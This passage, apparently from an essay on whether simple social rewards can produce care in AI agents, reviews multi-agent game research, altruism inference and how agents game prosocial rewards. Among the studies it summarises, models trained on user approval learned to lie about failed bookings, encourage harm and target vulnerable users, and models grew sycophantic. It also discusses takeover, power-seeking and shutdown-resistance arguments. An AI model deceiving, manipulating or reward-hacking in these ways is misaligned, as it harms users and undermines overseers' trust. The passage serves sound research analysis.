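Some researchers have tried to build agents that reciprocate. The best-known reciprocal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. This is hard to apply in a game like Cleanup, where no single move counts as cooperation. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduced a learning algorithm that reciprocates behavior extended over time. Its agents brought about prosocial outcomes alongside selfish learners in a two-player game and in five-player dilemmas. Their behavior depended strongly on what the other players did, as expected of conditional cooperation.

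Bowen Baker took another approach in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020). As the title indicates, he randomized how much agents cared about one another and left them uncertain about it, and they came to reciprocate and form teams. An agent that doesn't know whether another is friendly has to judge by the other's actions, which gives it a reason to respond in kind.

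More recent work makes agents cooperate by having them account for how their partners learn. Some methods, including Advantage Alignment, build in assumptions about the partner's learning rule. Others divide agents into fast learners and slower ones that learn to steer them. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that selfish agents could learn to cooperate without such assumptions or such a division.

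The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gave each player a reward of 1, and mutual defection gave 0. A player who defected against a cooperator got 2, and the cooperator lost 1. Each learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against a partner with a fixed strategy. That strategy consisted of five random probabilities, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out during the game.

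Weis and colleagues trace the resulting cooperation to extortion, in three steps:

1. Playing against many fixed strategies teaches an agent to identify its partner and adapt within a single game.
2. An agent that adapts is open to extortion. Suppose an extortioner cooperates in two rounds out of three as long as its partner always cooperates, and otherwise defects. It averages 4/3 per round, while the partner averages 1/3. The partner still does better by giving in than by accepting the 0 that mutual defection pays.
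3. When two extortioners meet, each pushes the other toward cooperation, and further training strengthens the change.

The researchers tested these steps separately. A new agent trained against a frozen adaptive one learned to extort it, and two extortioners trained together moved toward cooperation, but some of these pairs later returned to defection under one of the two learning algorithms. In the full setup, agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate with other learners. They ended up defecting against each other when the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told the agents who their partners were.

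This cooperation is conditional. Partway through training, the agents mostly defected once they had identified a fixed partner whose strategy did not resemble tit-for-tat. Such a partner resembles the powerless one in the test battery because both give the agent too little in return for cooperating.

In the same game, a final-round test can mislead. A selfish player has no reason to cooperate in round 100, the last round. But Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as a good stand-in for an endless game, because their small networks behave as if the game had no end. Cooperation in the last round would therefore be better evidence that the networks can't count rounds than that they care about others.

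### Inferring an altruism weight from behavior

Another way to study an agent's motives is to estimate, from its behavior, how much weight it puts on others. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that agent i in a group of n acts on

R_i = r_i + λ_i/(n−1) · Σ r_k

where the sum runs over the other members. This is benevolence with w = λ_i, which they call the altruism level and allow to be negative for spiteful agents. Here r_i is the agent's own preference, whether or not a designer built it in. The task is to recover both r_i and λ_i for every agent by observing how they behave.

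Observing an agent in one group is often not enough to tell why it helps. Suppose a chef's choices show that passing a plate to a colleague is worth 2 points to her, and the colleague gains 4 points from the plate. If she gets r points from the passing itself and weights the colleague's gain by λ, then r + 4λ = 2. She might simply like passing plates (r = 2, λ = 0) or do it entirely for the colleague (r = 0, λ = 0.5). Now suppose she works with someone who gains nothing from plates. Passing one is then worth only r to her, so λ is 0 if it is still worth 2 points and 0.5 if it is worth nothing. Frank learned about Suzie's motives in a similar way, when circumstances separated his company from the concert.

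The real problem is harder because the colleagues' preferences are also unknown. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can recover every agent's altruism level exactly, and its own rewards up to an added constant, from n + 1 agents. The proof assumes that each agent appears in two different groups and that the change of partners alters the effects of its actions in enough different ways.

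In practice, the observer has only a limited record of behavior. Their best method first infers which policies could plausibly have produced it. It then tests candidate rewards and altruism levels, and favors those under which each agent's policy is close to a sensible response to the others' policies.

They tested this in randomly generated three-player games and in a cooking game where two of three chefs work each shift. The table shows the error when the same amount of data comes from several groups or from just one. Random guessing has an error of 1.

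| | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism level, random games | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Altruism level, cooking game | 0.008 | 0.076 |
| Own rewards, cooking game | 0.016 | 0.225 |

The chefs were all selfish or slightly spiteful. Villin and Dimitrakakis nevertheless used the inferred rewards to build an AI partner with any level of altruism they chose. This partner helped a chef almost as much as one that knew the true rewards did. With rewards inferred by an earlier method, raising the AI's intended altruism did not help the chef and sometimes did harm.

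These results come from simulated agents that followed the assumed formula, so they don't show how well the formula describes people or trained neural networks. The proof also assumes that all agents choose with the same known degree of randomness. This assumption helps put their rewards on a common scale. The choices of the agent that preferred rest to apples could not provide that scale.

The method also gives each agent a single altruism level that doesn't depend on its partner or on past events. A reciprocator has no such level, and if it is observed only among cooperators, the method could misclassify its returned favors as altruism. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave altruism that depends on past events to future work.

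They also assume that agents know one another's preferences. The agent that kept waking its partner to deliver unwanted apples made the partner worse off, at some loss to itself. An observer who assumed that the agent knew what its partner wanted might conclude that it was spiteful, or that it enjoyed making deliveries.

Even a correct estimate of λ would not be enough to identify an agent's motive. If the agent cannot escape another's distress, wanting to stop witnessing it and caring about the other can produce the same choices, and so the same λ. To distinguish these motives, the observer would have to include situations where the agent can escape, as Batson's students could when they were free to leave the room.

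## How agents can game a prosocial reward

In Batson's experiment, students could end their own distress by leaving the room, which did nothing for Elaine. A trained agent may find similar shortcuts, because no reward can depend on another's welfare directly. It depends on a proxy, something designers can measure, such as a payoff, a facial expression or a thumbs-up. An agent can raise the proxy in four ways:

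1. It can help, so that the person's life improves and the proxy rises as a result.
2. It can change the person, for example with a drug or by persuading them to want less.
3. It can change the display, for example by getting an unhappy person to smile.
4. It can change what it perceives, for example by turning its camera away.

An agent wireheads another person when it raises the signal used to measure that person's welfare by directly changing their feelings or outward signs of emotion, without improving their life by their own standards. Examples include sedating a patient to quiet them and coaxing a smile out of an unhappy patient.

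### A worked example

Suppose a care robot loses reward while it perceives that a patient is in pain. Treating the cause takes 3 units of effort and gains the robot 5 units of reward. Sedating the patient takes 1 unit of effort and also gains 5, because the signs of pain disappear. Turning away takes no effort but gains only 4, because the robot still suspects that the patient is in pain.

| Action | Cost | Gain | Net reward | Net reward if sedation carries a penalty of 3 | Net reward if both shortcuts carry a penalty of 3 |
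|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sedate | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Look away | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

A robot that maximizes its reward is indifferent between sedating the patient and looking away, and prefers either to helping. If designers penalize only sedation, it looks away. It helps only when the penalties on both shortcuts exceed 2. If the robot escapes a penalty half the time, that penalty has to exceed 4. A shortcut that nobody thought of carries no penalty.

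Giving the gains more weight in the robot's reward does not solve the problem. If designers multiply the gains by w, the robot earns 5w − 3 for helping, 5w − 1 for sedation, and 4w for looking away. Helping beats looking away when w is above 3, but sedation beats helping by 2 at any w. The robot would choose helping if its deduction fell from 3 to less than 1, but a more capable robot might also find ways to sedate people with a smaller deduction.

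### Six failures and the evidence for them

Researchers have observed some failures of this kind in artificial agents. Others are only predictions, based on the reward formula or on how people behave.

| Failure | What earns the reward | The shortcut | Evidence in artificial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling down | Equal payoffs | Make the richer agent poorer | Observed in a simple grid game |
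| Threats | Changes in others' behavior | Threaten them | Argued from the formula |
| Imposing one's own tastes | Welfare as the agent would judge it for itself | Give others what the agent likes | Argued |
| Wireheading another | Someone's feelings or approval | Act on the feelings or the approval directly | Observed for approval, with simulated users; argued for feelings |
| Ignoring sufferers | Less perceived distress | Stop perceiving it | Argued; observed in people |
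| Exploitation by feigned distress | Relief of displayed distress | Others display distress they don't feel | Partly observed in language models |

The envy term in inequity aversion rewards an agent for levelling down. With an envy weight of α = 0.5, an agent with 4 points gains as much by destroying 6 of a neighbor's 10 points as by earning 2 more for itself. In work by Hughes and colleagues, envious agents deleted a richer neighbor's apples, but the same motive was useful in Harvest, where punishment protected a shared resource.

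Threats are a less certain danger. An agent earns the same influence reward for a threat as for a helpful signal that changes behavior equally, but Jaques and colleagues found that agents trained with this reward cooperated more in their games. They caution that this may depend on the environment and on how designers balance influence against the task reward. The closest example is the language model that learned to turn players' votes against an innocent target in Werewolf, though it used deception rather than threats.

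An agent can also mean well but misjudge what others like, as did the hypothetical agent that kept bringing apples to a partner who wanted to rest. Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* that even accurate sympathy can do harm by helping one person at another's expense or by making someone feel better now but worse later.

A subtler way of looking away is to stop regarding the sufferer as someone who matters. Byrnes argues that because sympathy makes another's suffering unpleasant, it gives people a motive to see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant, less than a person, or actually doing fine. He finds it puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people like to imagine others admiring their compassion, that anxiety holds their attention against their will, and that love and a general interest in people also help.

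An artificial agent that learns for itself who counts as a person could have the same incentive to exclude those who suffer, because it would no longer be penalized for their suffering.

In the last failure, others game the agent. If an agent makes sacrifices to meet others' needs, anyone who can fake a need can benefit repeatedly. Byrnes notes that caring about someone lets them manipulate you through the emotions they feel or pretend to feel. Zhou and colleagues add that agents that only restrain themselves cannot regulate selfish exploiters.

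Language models respond to displayed emotion. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models on example replies rewritten to sound warmer. The warm models made 7.4 percentage points more errors than the originals on factual and medical questions. When the researchers added a statement of sadness to the question, the gap was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 without any personal context. Nobody was sad, so a false display of emotion was enough to widen the gap. Models fine-tuned to sound cold did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the extra errors.

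*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) also found, using posts from two Reddit forums, that emotional context makes models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with users. Both studies show that a display of emotion can change what a model tells people, but neither shows people feigning distress to get something valuable from a model.

### Byrnes's bliss-maximizing argument

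*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes the most extreme form of wireheading another, an AI that forces heroin on everyone. Byrnes worries about this because he expects Sympathy Reward to create a goal that is, to a first approximation, more pleasure and less displeasure, with no restriction on how the agent brings them about. To an AI with only this goal, people's objections would matter only as displeasure, which the drug would remove. If it were very powerful, it might even kill everyone and fill the universe with hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to feel pleasure.

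Byrnes sees a weaker version of the same motive in people. Sympathy gives them some reason to put an unhappy person into an experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies pleasant illusions, even if that person refuses, or to slip antidepressants into someone's drink. He thinks sympathy also contributed to the use of lobotomies, and that people mostly resist this motive because of Approval Reward.

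No experiment has tested this argument. It assumes that the AI is powerful enough to override everyone and that its learned goal closely matches its reward. Training can produce a different goal, as with the care robot that might learn just to carry a tray at noon. The argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of the reward than as a prediction about every agent trained on it.

### Would a desire for approval restrain it?

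Byrnes is unsure whether adding Approval Reward would be enough, and presents his doubts as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist says that an AI that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. It would have no reason to fear getting caught, so rewarding approval might produce prosocial behavior only among agents of comparable power.

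The optimist replies that approval also produces pride in one's virtues, which doesn't depend on winning anyone over. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, but this gives them no reason to brainwash that character. The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional contact with people who might really disapprove, and that isolation and unchecked power both lead people astray. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. If people do need that contact, designers might find and adjust the mechanism responsible. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

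The optimist and the pessimist also disagree about whether an AI that wanted bliss but respected social norms might slowly shift the norms until they permitted what it wanted. The optimist expects the AI's respect for norms to make it notice this pattern and object. The pessimist points out that human culture drifts with little forethought. The optimist replies that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single dominant AI could plan ahead. Byrnes ends up thinking this failure could happen in practice, but he no longer considers it unsolvable in principle.

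Much of this exchange relies on analogies with people. The optimist's argument also requires an AI to recognize its own manipulation, and experiments on language models give some reason to doubt that it would.

### Language models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The table shows what these users rewarded in four settings and what the model learned.

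| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the harm |
| Booking | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

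The model had already been through safety training, and at the start it almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from details about them and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

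When Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. This is a problem for Byrnes's optimist, because training seems able to distort a model's judgment of its own influence as well as its behavior. The finding doesn't prove that the model planned to manipulate users, since written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply.

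The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm with good ratings, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. The study therefore shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but it doesn't measure how often real people give them.

Data from real users suggests that severe cases are rare but that user approval is a poor way to detect them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The data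 can't show whether approval caused the behavior, and some people may want to defer to an adviser.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Sycophancy also increased users' trust in the models.

The reward can come from an AI judge instead of a user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy. Its criteria for social harmony included rewarding responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained some copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on criteria for 20 such values and other copies on criteria for their opposites.

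The copies trained on the values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. This effect is modest, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen values had mixed effects. But the gap between the copies trained on the picked values and those trained on their opposites widened throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000. Human ratings may contribute less to wrongful agreement than many researchers assumed. In three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable response only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often did so where agreement was justified.

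### Changing what people want

An agent rewarded for satisfying someone's preferences can increase its reward by changing those preferences, though this still seems a better goal than winning the person's approval. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem with a reward function R_θ that depends on a person's state of mind, θ. The agent's actions can change θ, so designers have to choose which θ to use when scoring the outcome.

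In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him a believer who wants more. If Bob scores each step by his views at the time, the first conspiracy theory earns −100 and each later one earns +100. Over H steps the total is

−100 + 100·(H − 1)

which is positive from the third step on, so the AI does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple worlds where the AI can change someone's preferences once, irreversibly. If the person's average reward afterward can be higher than the best available without the change, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

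Scoring every outcome by Bob's original views would protect him from conversion. But if he were already a believer when training began, the AI would keep him a believer even if he later changed his mind. Serving someone's original preferences can also make them miserable. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

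Planning over a shorter period prevents some slow forms of manipulation, but it also leaves long-term damage out of the agent's decisions. An agent that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their own most cautious proposal allows only policies that every version of the person, including those the AI could create, considers at least as good as doing nothing, and in Bob's case the only such policy is doing nothing. They also point out that the influence can look desirable if the same numbers describe a different story, such as one where Bob is a reluctant student who comes to love mathematics. The formula alone therefore can't determine which influence is acceptable. These are toy examples, but they show that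 each objective can fail.

### Possible remedies

Combining several rewards helps if they fail in different situations. Suppose the care robot also gains 3 when the patient becomes more active and loses 3 when the patient becomes less so. Helping now earns 5, looking away 4 and sedation 1. But giving a drug that made the patient cheerful and active while the illness got worse could still earn more than treatment.

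Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer users away from booking, which the second model was worse at detecting. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to make the therapy model safer, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Wang and colleagues hoped that training on varied simulated users would make their emotion reward harder to game. The model that singled out 2% of its users suggests that variety may not be enough, since a model can learn a different trick for each kind of person.

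*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty for replies that mirror the user's emotion too closely:

reward = helpfulness − 0.1 · max(0, similarity − 0.3)

Even a perfect match would lower the reward by only 0.07. These numbers are meant as a theoretical starting point. The penalty also applies to tone, so a model could avoid it by endorsing a false belief in a neutral tone.

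*Position* (2026) argues for optimizing models for people's well-being instead of short-term approval. It describes conversations in which users were frightened by what they were experiencing, while the assistant kept affirming their delusions. Measuring well-being over a longer period could expose this damage, but it could also make slow manipulation more rewarding, as in Bob's case.

Requiring consent would rule out forced bliss while still allowing a patient to choose anesthesia. But an agent can influence consent by choosing what to tell people. In the advice setting, users made their own choice after the model had left out the drawbacks. Consent given afterward is no better, because Bob approves of his conversion once he has been converted. Consent given in advance could trap Derek in a life he hates. Consent is most useful when the decision is reversible and the person has a source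 of information other than the agent.

Designers could also limit how much an AI influences people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that forbids an AI from making someone's preferences develop differently than they would have without it. Designers would need to know how those preferences would have developed, and the rule could stop a tutor or therapy chatbot from doing its job. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) instead proposes limits on how far an AI can shift preferences at any one step and in total. A limit on the total could slow the gradual change in norms that worries Byrnes's pessimist, if anyone could measure those shifts reliably. It would still treat a good teacher's influence the same as a manipulator's, so designers would need another way to tell them apart.

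## What game results show about the compact-generator hypothesis

No experiment has directly tested the strong form of the compact-generator hypothesis, that simple rewards can produce human-like care that persists in new situations. To get there from agents that clean rivers and share food, someone would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. The social rewards in these experiments are short.
2. These rewards cause the agents' prosocial behavior.
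3. The behavior carries over to new partners and situations.
4. What holds for small agents in simple worlds also holds for much more capable ones.
5. The result resembles human care and not just cooperation.

If each of the five steps independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. Some steps are also much better supported by evidence than others.

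### What the short formulas leave out

The inequity-aversion formula is short. It has two weights, and the version for games that unfold over time adds a decay rate. But the formula only works because designers supply several other things.

| What the formula needs | How designers supply it | What an agent outside a simulation would need |
|---|---|---|
| How others are doing | The program gives each agent the others' rewards | A way to judge welfare from what it sees and hears |
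| Who counts | The sum runs over a fixed list of players | A way to tell people from teddy bears |
| How much each term matters | Researchers tune the weights for each game | A rule that adjusts the weights to the situation |
| Similar minds and bodies | Every agent is built alike | A way to understand bodies and tastes unlike its own |

Giving agents access to others' rewards hides the largest part of the problem. One line of code that reads another player's score replaces everything a person does to work out that a friend is miserable. Mohamed and colleagues removed this access, but their agents still relied on seeing what the other agents saw and, in the main experiments, on having the same rewards.

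In the task where both agents moved around a field, Yoshida and Man also gave the two agents the same network weights and trained them on pooled experience, so an agent that rescued its partner was rescuing a copy of itself.

The weights are a problem even in the simplest games. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) gives the guilt weight above which an inequity-averse player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator:

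(T − R)/(T − S)

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates with a cooperator only if its guilt weight is above 0.4. If betraying a cooperator paid 20 instead of 5, the threshold would be 0.85. An agent with a guilt weight of 0.5 would cooperate with a cooperator in the first game and betray the same partner in the second. Whether to use guilt or envy also differs between Cleanup and Harvest.

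A defender of the hypothesis can answer that none of this makes the specification long. Mohamed's agents learned to estimate what earlier agents had been told, and Kuhn's system found other agents without labels. Even Byrnes's estimate of a few thousand lines of code would count as short. This reply is fair, but it depends on future progress in perceiving other agents' welfare, and the two-weight formulas don't show how much innate machinery that would take.

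### Is helping just what the designers put in?

An agent rewarded when its partner does well will tend to help its partner. Critics can fairly call this result circular, because the designers built the partner's welfare into the reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, we can calculate from the payoffs that a fully benevolent player will cooperate, without running an experiment.

An experiment is more informative when its outcome could easily have been different. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents, for example, did not feed a visibly starving partner. Some social rewards also failed to produce the behavior they seemed to describe. McKee's prosocial agents hardly cleaned the river, and Mohamed's inequity-averse agents fired at one another in the orchard.

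Results from a few games provide only limited evidence. The skeptical reviewer of the inequity-aversion paper by Hughes and colleagues pointed out that the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with the number of players, and doubted that the experiments had explored them systematically. The reviewer later agreed that the method could apply to a wide range of problems. Other researchers have since used the same rewards in many games, with very uneven results.

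Cooperation can also appear without any social reward, as it did among the selfish agents of Weis and colleagues. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) seeks cooperation in sequential social dilemmas by having an agent model its opponent, without changing anyone's reward. So cooperation alone is poor evidence of a social drive. But most of the experiments compare agents with and without the social reward, and the difference is often large. The claim that these rewards change behavior is probably the best-supported step in the argument, even if they sometimes do so by helping agents explore.

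The circularity objection still matters because a generator of values should produce more than its designers put into it. Singh's simulated animals did this on a small scale when they learned routes between food and water from four reward numbers. The equivalent for care would be an agent that helps people and meets needs it never encountered in training.

### Melting Pot

Most of the agents described so far played only with the partners they had trained with. Such a group can learn habits that work only among its own members. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of games that test how agents treat others they have not trained with.

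Agents get unlimited practice in a game among themselves. The researchers separately train a background population of bots, such as one for Cleanup that cleans only while other players are cleaning. The agents are then tested with these bots, which they have never met, and can't learn during the test. In some tests a few bots join a group of agents, and in others a few agents join a group of bots. The first release had 21 games and more than 80 tests.

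Leibo and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps each, using three learning algorithms. For each algorithm, they compared selfish agents with prosocial ones, whose reward was the average payoff of the group. In a group of N, this is equivalent to benevolence with w = N − 1, so each agent's reward counts every other player's apples as much as the agent's own.

Overall, the prosocial agents earned less than the selfish ones. In a stag hunt and another coordination game, prosocial agents trained with two of the algorithms did about as well as selfish ones during training, but scored closer to random play among strangers. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had only learned to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Sharing rewards also made learning harder, because an agent could collect its share of the group's reward while doing nothing. The exception was Cleanup, where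 only prosocial agents did significantly better than agents that acted at random.

These scores count only what the trained agents earned. An appendix reports the strangers' earnings in tests where strangers were the majority and the game was not purely competitive. On average, strangers earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones, usually without their earnings becoming more unequal. The main exceptions were games that the prosocial agents had never learned to play well. In a version of Chicken, the strangers' earnings rose enormously but inequality also rose slightly, probably because not every stranger could find a prosocial agent to exploit.

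The prosocial behavior carried over to strangers, and it often reduced the agents' own earnings. Lower earnings count as failure on a benchmark that ranks agents by what they earn. The result is mildly encouraging for the hypothesis, but an agent with a fixed habit of cooperating would have behaved the same way as one that valued the strangers' welfare.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 50 games and 250 tests. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they did best in Cleanup, two versions of Harvest, a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, which had been one of their failures a year earlier. The researchers had since changed the learning algorithms and many of the tests, and they ran each algorithm only three times per game, so the effect of a social reward seems to depend on details unrelated to its formula.

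In a game called Coins, none of the algorithms learned to cooperate. Their scores still looked good because the bottom of the scale was the score of an agent acting at random, which did terribly. But in one cooking test, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the bots' way.

Melting Pot tests how agents behave with new partners much better than it tests how they behave in new situations. A policy trained in one game can't play another, because what the agent sees and the actions it can take may differ. Melting Pot therefore can't show whether an agent that learned to be generous with apples would be generous with anything else.

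Some later studies don't test agents with strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024) trained and tested its agents only in the original Melting Pot games and gave each agent the sum of all agents' rewards. That is a reasonable way to study teamwork, but it can't show how agents treat strangers.

### Contests and newer tests

In 2023, a public contest used four of the games, including Cleanup and a prisoner's dilemma. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that 23 teams reached the final, which had 51 tests that no team could train on beforehand. Eight teams beat the best earlier result.

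The winner's designers wrote separate rules for each game, including rules for telling teammates from strangers, so none of its behavior was learned. Many teams scored highly while the strangers around them did badly. In one recorded case, two agents from the same team killed the only outsider and then shared the territory peacefully. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked teams on more than the earnings of each team's own agents.

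Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalyzed the results using labels for what each test demanded, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. They estimated the probability that each entry had each ability, and how well it did when a test demanded none of them. The top entries stood out mainly on this last measure. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The labels were sparse and predicted the scores poorly for several entries, so the individual profiles are uncertain. But the leaders seem to have gained much of their advantage where cooperation didn't matter.

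In a successor contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams wrote code around the same small language model, Gemma 2. The resulting agents haggled over fruit, organized strikes and negotiated alliances in unfamiliar scenarios. They averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score, to 1, the highest. Only five did significantly better than a simple agent designed to act rationally. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, and likewise when it called for discouraging antisocial behavior.

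Several teams said their agents had scored much higher during development, which suggests that the teams had tailored the agents to the practice scenarios. Gemma 2 is far weaker than current models, so the scores are little evidence of what language models can do now, but the gap between practice and test results remains relevant.

Agents can fail with unfamiliar partners even when all players share the same reward. *PopGen* (2026) tested this in Overcooked, a game in which players prepare meals together. Agents that had trained only with copies of themselves earned nothing with their worst partners, and so did agents from an earlier method that trains with a varied population. Training with a more diverse set of partners raised these lowest scores. Some of the prosocial agents' trouble in Melting Pot may therefore have come from too little practice with different partners rather than a defect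 in their values.

### From small agents to capable ones

The agents in Melting Pot had a memory of 128 units, which is tiny by modern AI standards. Their failures are weak evidence against the hypothesis, which is about a powerful learner with rich experience. Some of those failures may come from poor credit assignment, which a better learner could overcome.

More capable agents can also find shortcuts more easily, so the same reward could lead a small agent to help others and a more capable one to manipulate them.

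Yudkowsky and Soares make a more general argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Training rewards behavior, and many different motives can produce the same behavior. They think AIs built with current methods will end up with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards during training, and will act on those drives disastrously once they are powerful. If this is right, even a perfect formula for kindness would not be enough, because the formula doesn't determine what the learner comes to want.

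The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who reviewed this argument shortly before joining Anthropic, thinks it proves less than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. Evolution could not have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no such concept. But language models learn what "honest" and "helpful" mean early in their training, so those concepts can shape their motives. Carlsmith also objects to counting every case of bad behavior as evidence that alignment is hard while ignoring the cases where models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

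His reply helps with language models, which learn such concepts from human writing, but not much with the compact-generator hypothesis. An agent that starts with only a short reward has no such concepts, and nobody has yet trained such an agent to have anything like a language model's general ability.

### Care, cooperation and safety

Researchers who study social dilemmas usually want agents that cooperate without being exploited. Piche and colleagues define a robust agent as one that stops cooperating when it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative. Leibo and colleagues likewise conclude that agents will need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to circumstances to do well in Melting Pot. Progress toward these goals could make agents behave less as if they care about others and more as if they are trading cooperation for cooperation.

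Reciprocity and concern are compatible in people, who can refuse to lend money to a swindler and still pull him out of a river. Most of these games offer only one good, such as apples or coins, and an agent can be generous only by leaving more of it for someone else. It can't show whether it would notice loneliness, respect a refusal, or help someone toward a goal it finds pointless. Most of these games therefore lack the situations needed to distinguish concern from reciprocity or from the wish to escape distress.

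Carlsmith argues that safety may not require anything so human. He accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals could ruin the future if it pursued them with unlimited power. That would matter most for what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one that people trust to run everything without correction. Carlsmith thinks developers should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, because that leaves more room for error.

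The important question is then whether the AI rejects opportunities to seize power. Carlsmith compares this to a person who won't lie now, even if refusing means telling five lies later. Such a person rejects actions that count as lies rather than trying to minimize lying in the world. An AI could likewise reject actions such as resisting shutdown, and its reasons need not resemble a human's. He points out that image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, yet many are reliable enough to use.

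In Carlsmith's account, whether an AI goes rogue depends on how satisfied it is with its permitted options, how averse it is to the methods required, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI will have many strange drives, at least one of which will be impossible to satisfy fully. Carlsmith answers that a little ambition need not outweigh everything else, especially if people limit the AI's opportunities.

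He worries that an AI pursuing a long-term goal may search for a harmful plan that its prohibitions don't quite cover, and that strange motives make it harder to predict which plans it will reject. He calls relying on such motives in a smarter-than-human AI extremely dangerous, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

If Carlsmith is right, a social reward could be useful without producing human-like care, and efforts to make AI safe could still succeed if the strong hypothesis fails. Carlsmith being right would not make that hypothesis more likely to be true.

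### How much a success should count

Suppose someone gives the strong hypothesis a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. Researchers then add a social term to the reward in a new grid game, and the agents cooperate. This was very likely if the hypothesis is true, say 0.95. It was also likely if the hypothesis is false, say 0.8, because a short reward can produce cooperation in a game without being able to produce human-like care. By Bayes' rule, the result multiplies the odds by

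0.95/0.8 ≈ 1.19

and the 20% becomes 23%. The table compares this with a harder test, which agents would pass half the time if the hypothesis were true and only 5% of the time if it were false. All the probabilities are illustrative.

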